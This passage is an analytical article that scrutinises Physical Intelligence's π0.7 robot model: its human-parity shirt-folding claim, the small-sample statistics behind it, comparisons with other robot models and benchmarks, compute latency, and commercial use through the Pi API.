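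The robot earns one point for each of three folds and up to three more for the quality of the finished shirt. A fold's edge can be up to five inches out of line. Success requires all six points, so an operator could complete every fold and still fail because the shirt was untidy.

| | Task progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

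Ai and colleagues conclude that π0.7's success rate matches the operators', and The Decoder reported the comparison as the company's claim. They also describe the task progress as matching in a caption, although π0.7 was 5.3 points behind. The announcement calls the robot's folding consistent, although the robot fails with one shirt in five.

The failed attempts were less alike. As the gap between its two figures implies, π0.7's failures earned only about 28% of the available points on average. The same calculation for the operators gives

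$$\frac{90.9-80.6}{100-80.6} \approx 53\%$$

or about 3.2 points out of six, against 1.7 for π0.7. Some of the operators' failures may have been finished but untidy shirts, while π0.7 more often left the shirt far from folded. For someone who has to put the failures right, that matters even if the success rates are equal.

#### A percentage that doesn't fit

The operators' 80.6% success rate can't come from 30 attempts, because 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%. No number of attempts below 31 gives 80.6% after rounding. Averaging each person's success rate would give the same result as pooling the attempts, because everyone made the same number.

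Their 90.9% progress doesn't fit 30 attempts either. Those attempts were worth 180 points, and if graders gave only whole points, no possible total rounds to 90.9%.

A 31st attempt would explain both figures, since 25 successes in 31 attempts is 80.6% and 169 points out of 186 is 90.9%. An operator may have made one extra attempt that the team counted, but the paper doesn't mention one or explain the discrepancy. The extra attempt would make little difference to the comparison, since the success rate with 30 attempts would have been almost the same.

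More importantly, the paper doesn't give the number of attempts π0.7 made. If its success rate was exactly 80% and graders gave whole points, the only attempt counts below 60 that fit both of π0.7's figures are 15, 30 and 45.

### How many attempts parity would need

With so few attempts, the true success rate could be well above or below the measured one. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which applies it to small batches of robot training trials, gives its endpoints as

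$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured success rate, $n$ the number of attempts, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 24 successes in 30 attempts, the interval runs from about 63% to 90%. If π0.7 made only 15 attempts and succeeded in 12, it runs from 55% to 93%.

The model and the operators each made about 30 attempts, so a 95% interval for the difference between their success rates extends roughly 20 points in either direction. The model could be as good as the operators, or nearly 20 points worse or better, which makes the results weak evidence for the claim of parity.

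Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 120 attempts by the model and as many by people. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes more, about 356 independent attempts per model, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Few robotics groups run that many. According to *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs on real robots, the most common number is 10 to 20, so Physical Intelligence's human study is larger than usual.

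Even these calculations are optimistic, because they assume that the attempts are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot attempts may be correlated when they share an operator or a set-up. Three attempts by one person are likely to resemble each other, since a skilled operator tends to do well in all of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person and each person makes $m$ attempts, then $n$ attempts are worth only

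$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the operators' 30 attempts carry about as much information as 19.

The quality score is also somewhat uncertain because someone has to judge how neat a shirt is. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a study by the Toyota Research Institute, people who had not run the robot tests rechecked the answers on about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts. The π0.7 paper doesn't describe a second check of the shirts or mention whether graders knew if a person or the model had folded them.

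More attempts with the same shirt on the same robot would settle how π0.7 compares with people at this job, but would reveal little about other jobs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly argues that, for unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts. For the company's 60% to 80% range, the number of new tasks and new pairings the team tried matters most, and judging by the success rates in the paper, that number is small.

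### First attempts and practised work

The human score is also a low standard for comparison, because people improve quickly with practice. In *Mobile ALOHA* (2024), eight people remotely controlled a two-armed mobile robot through a system they had never used before. Between the first and fifth attempts, their average time to wipe up spilled wine fell from 46 to 28 seconds, and their average time for a task with a cabinet fell from 75 to 36 seconds. By then, the average participant was close to an expert's speed.

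That test measured speed rather than success, and the operators in the UR5e study started with far more experience. Still, those operators would probably have folded more shirts correctly after an afternoon on the new robot. π0.7 wouldn't improve with repetition that way, because its parameters stay fixed while it works.

Only the first of each operator's three attempts was strictly zero-shot. By the third, the operator had already folded two shirts on the UR5e, which gave people a small advantage over the model. The team published only the combined result for the three rounds, which doesn't show how large that advantage was.

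Operators' first attempts are a reasonable standard for judging how well a skill carries over to a new robot. The team also concludes that robots could learn skills from cheap, light arms, which would spare people the expense of recording demonstrations on heavy industrial ones. But operators get better at folding shirts as they record demonstrations. To replace them, π0.7 would have to match their practised work, and the paper does not measure whether it can do so on the UR5e.

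## Comparison with other models, computing needs and use outside the laboratory

Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 only with its own earlier models and with ten people who folded shirts by remote control. The team acknowledged to TechCrunch that standardized benchmarks for robotics don't really exist. An article on BusinessGhana points out that this makes it hard for outsiders to check the company's claims.

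Comparison is difficult partly because robot tests are expensive. A developer can put thousands of exam questions to a language model overnight, but a robot test needs a robot, a room and somebody to reset the objects after each attempt. According to *X2Real* (2026), a paper on a simulated benchmark, the number of available robots and test environments limits real-world testing. Two laboratories can also get different scores for the same model on the same task because of small differences in the set-up. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions lighting, camera position, the surface of the table and how accurately people reset the scene.

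### What the company's own comparisons leave open

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with specialist versions of older models on ten demanding but familiar tasks. For four of the tasks, the specialists had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. π0.7 roughly matched these specialists, and it had more successes per hour at building boxes and folding varied laundry.

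The charts give successes per hour only as a multiple of the specialist's rate, so readers can't compare π0.7's pace with another company's robot. Since π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of those specialists, the result shows that one network can learn the skills of several. The comparison didn't include models from Google, Xiaomi or the Chinese company Galaxea, so it doesn't show how π0.7 performs against them.

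Many outside groups have tested π0.5, but their results can't be used to rank π0.7 against other models. π0.7 clearly beat π0.5 in Physical Intelligence's tests, and other models have beaten π0.5 elsewhere. But the size of a lead over π0.5 depends on the tasks, so leads from different tests can't be compared.

### Shared tests since April

RoboDojo, published in July 2026, is one of the broadest shared tests. Chen and colleagues ran 30 models on 42 simulated tasks and ten models on 18 tasks with real robots. Three people scored each real attempt under a double-blind procedure. The tests included π0 and π0.5 but not π0.7. On the real robots, π0.5 had the highest success rate of any model, at 12.8%, while expert human operators completed every attempt.

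One group of eight simulated tasks comes close to testing the main claim about π0.7, because the model has to recombine skills it was trained on in other tasks. Human operators succeeded in about 80% of attempts, and the best model, again π0.5, in 1.7%. That figure is a poor guide to how π0.7 would score, because the benchmark supplied only about 21 hours of recordings for adapting each model to its simulated robot, and π0.7 learned from far more varied data than π0.5 did. Still, it shows how hard recombination is on tasks that the model's developer didn't choose.

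A second shared test, RoboLab, consists largely of picking up and placing objects in simulation. On 5 December 2026, NVIDIA's leaderboard for it included π0, its variant π0-FAST, and π0.5, but not π0.7. π0.5 had succeeded in 28.0% of 1,200 attempts, and the leader, AMP1, in 86.0% of 3,000. π0.5 ranked second on RoboLab when *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reviewed the field in June, but 13 entries ranked above it by December. Beating π0.5, as π0.7 did in April, therefore no longer indicates much about how a model compares with others.

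π0.7 is most likely absent because outsiders can't download it. Physical Intelligence's collection of open models, *openpi*, contains only π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. That also explains why the outside studies of wording and planning used the older models. RoboDojo's verified leaderboard requires developers to release the model they enter.

No outside group appears to have published a test of π0.7. Physical Intelligence could have had it tested through RoboDojo without releasing it, because RoboDojo lets developers connect a private model over the internet and reports those results separately. The company also has expertise in this kind of testing. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, who all worked on π0.7, co-wrote *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which presents a shared test where volunteers compare pairs of models on real robot arms. Some of the volunteer teams often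 didn't finish the comparisons assigned to them.

### How other developers report untrained performance

Other companies that released robot models in 2026 also claim their models can do things without specific training, but they report this in very different ways.

| Model | What was new in the test | Result without further training | Result after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | The task, or the task on that robot | 60% to 80% success; total attempts not given | None given for new tasks |
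| G0.7 (Galaxea) | No training for the specific task | 39 successes in 75 attempts | 90% and 100% on two long tasks, with about 5 hours of demonstrations each |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | The surroundings and the objects | Charts of success rates | 75% on four new tasks, with under 10 hours of demonstrations each on average |
| Gemini Robotics 2 (Google DeepMind) | Tasks it was not trained on | No figure in the announcement | No figure in the announcement |

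杨 (2026) reports in *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7* that Galaxea's G0.7 model successfully picked up and placed objects in 48% of 25 attempts on one robot and 54% of 50 attempts on another. Overall, it succeeded in 39 of 75 attempts, or 52%.

G0.7 succeeded in 39 of 75 attempts (52%), below π0.7's 60% to 80%. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% Wilson interval for G0.7's success rate runs from about 41% to 63%, which overlaps with π0.7's range. More attempts wouldn't make the two figures comparable, because the robots had different tasks. π0.7's new tasks include pressing down a plunger and wiping a ruler. If G0.7 had to find unfamiliar objects on a crowded table, it could be the better model and still have the lower score.

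Even the word "unseen" means different things for different models. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes tests in places and with objects that were new to the model, but the company had recorded over 7,200 hours of robots doing chores in real homes, such as tidying a sofa. A model can be well trained on a chore and still be tested in an unfamiliar room. For π0.7, "unseen" meant that the chore itself was new or that nobody had recorded it on that robot.

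Xiaomi's page shows its results without added demonstrations as curves that rise with model size and the amount of data. It gives its clearest numbers for the tests with added demonstrations, where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 reached 75% and π0.5 reached 40% with the same data. Xiaomi did not include π0.7 in that comparison.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says its model can complete tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before", but gives no success rate. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that DeepMind's own figures show the robots are still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks.

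π0.5 shows how little a success rate means away from its test. It scored 12.8% on RoboDojo's real robots, 28.0% in RoboLab and 40% in Xiaomi's comparison. Those scores come from different versions of π0.5, since some testers trained it further on their own tasks, but the same would be true of most comparisons between companies. To rank π0.7 against G0.7, somebody would have to run both on the same robot, with the same objects, instructions and graders.

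### Computing needs and delay

π0.7 runs on an H100, an NVIDIA processor built for data centers. Ai and colleagues report that the simplest version takes 38 milliseconds to produce a chunk of movement from three camera views. Past images and subgoal images raise this to as much as 127 milliseconds. At 50 steps a second, the robot takes about two steps during the shorter delay and six during the longer one.

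The robot continues with the previous chunk of actions while the network computes the next. To make the transition between chunks smooth, the team trained the network with simulated delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds. In the slowest case, this leaves about 113 milliseconds to spare, which a poor connection to a distant server could use up.

Subgoal images take much longer to generate. The world model needs four more H100s and 1.25 seconds for each set, even after the team reduced the precision of its arithmetic to speed it up. A robot that uses these images therefore needs at least five H100s. During those 1.25 seconds, the robot takes about 62 steps and starts two to four new action chunks, all guided by the previous images.

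An old image could mislead the robot when the coach moves on to a new instruction, because the network may briefly have the new instruction with the previous image. For example, the instruction could be "close the air fryer" while the image still shows the potato going in, and the robot could hesitate or reach for the wrong thing.

The scene can also change while the instruction stays the same. If the potato slips out of the gripper just after the world model has received its camera views, the new image will take no account of the accident. The system asks for another image only after four seconds, and that one takes a further 1.25 seconds to arrive. By then the camera views behind the old image are at least

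$$4 + 1.25 = 5.25 \text{ seconds}$$

old, or 6.5 seconds if the four-second clock starts when an image is finished and not when the system requests it. In the meantime, the robot might carry an empty gripper to the basket.

The network has some protection against this. It always receives the current camera images, which can show that the potato is gone. The team also prepared it for imperfect timing by taking three quarters of the real subgoal images in training from a random moment up to four seconds ahead, and the rest from the end of the step. But all of these images showed the present or the future. If the robot finishes a step before the subgoal image for it arrives, the image shows something already done, a situation that was rare or absent in training.

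In the coached kitchen tasks, the images did more good than harm. Ai and colleagues don't report how much better π0.7 would have done if the images had arrived faster, or how often a late image caused a mistake.

Galaxea's G0.7 learns to predict video during training but skips that step when it controls a robot, to avoid the delay. According to 杨, it produces a chunk of actions in 60 milliseconds on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. When the model generated the future images first, it took 7.6 times as long, and the robot succeeded in 39 of 75 attempts either way.

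G0.7 did not measurably benefit from pictures at run time, whereas π0.7 did in the microwave task. This may be because π0.7's pictures come from a separate model with its own knowledge. For robots without a reliable connection, Google also offers Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself, according to Parada.

### Commercial use

In April, TechCrunch asked Levine when a system based on the π0.7 results might be ready for real-world use. He said there was good reason to be optimistic and that progress had been faster than expected, but declined to give a date: "it's very hard for me to answer that question."

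Customers were already using the company's earlier models by then, with a good deal of help. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two partners that had fine-tuned π0.6 for their work. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's initial training data, interventions per load fell by half. Ultra's robots pack orders in warehouses. One worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, which would mean about 17 minutes of human control in eight hours if the figure refers to time.

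On 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a beta version of the Pi API, a service that lets other firms train and run its models over the internet. The company says customers upload demonstrations of their task, fine-tune a model on them, test it on their robot and use its failures to decide what to record next. One early user, Almond, spent four days on this cycle to get a robot to remove rough edges from small parts. The announcement includes no success rates for such jobs. Some early users had trouble with their network connections, which is a weakness because most of the robots depend on a remote server for their next movement.

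#### Is π0.7 the model on offer?

The company says the service provides its "latest models" but doesn't name π0.7. Customers may well be using π0.7 or a version of it, since it was the newest model named on the company's homepage. But nothing published confirms this, and the company says it can update the service's models rapidly. Customers' results with the API are therefore not evidence about π0.7 in particular.

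#### Prompting and data collection

In April, Ai and colleagues hoped that prompting and coaching would replace recording new movements, but six months later, using the company's product still begins with recording them.

The 60% to 80% success rate on new tasks is too low for a warehouse, which can't accept a robot that fails on one order in four. Some customers also have machines very unlike those in the paper. One of them, Actor, runs a wheel loader that fills dump trucks.

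π0.7's ability to generalize could still be useful to a customer. A model that can already grasp and open things may need fewer demonstrations, and the company says its latest model learns more from less data. Clear instructions can also help. Ultra found that π0.6 followed prompts better than its predecessor, which let Ultra split its packing jobs into smaller steps and cover more variations of its customers' work.

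It would be useful to know how many hours of demonstrations a customer needs to reach, say, 95% success with π0.7 and with π0.5. Physical Intelligence has not published this comparison, though Xiaomi has published one of this kind between its own model and π0.5.
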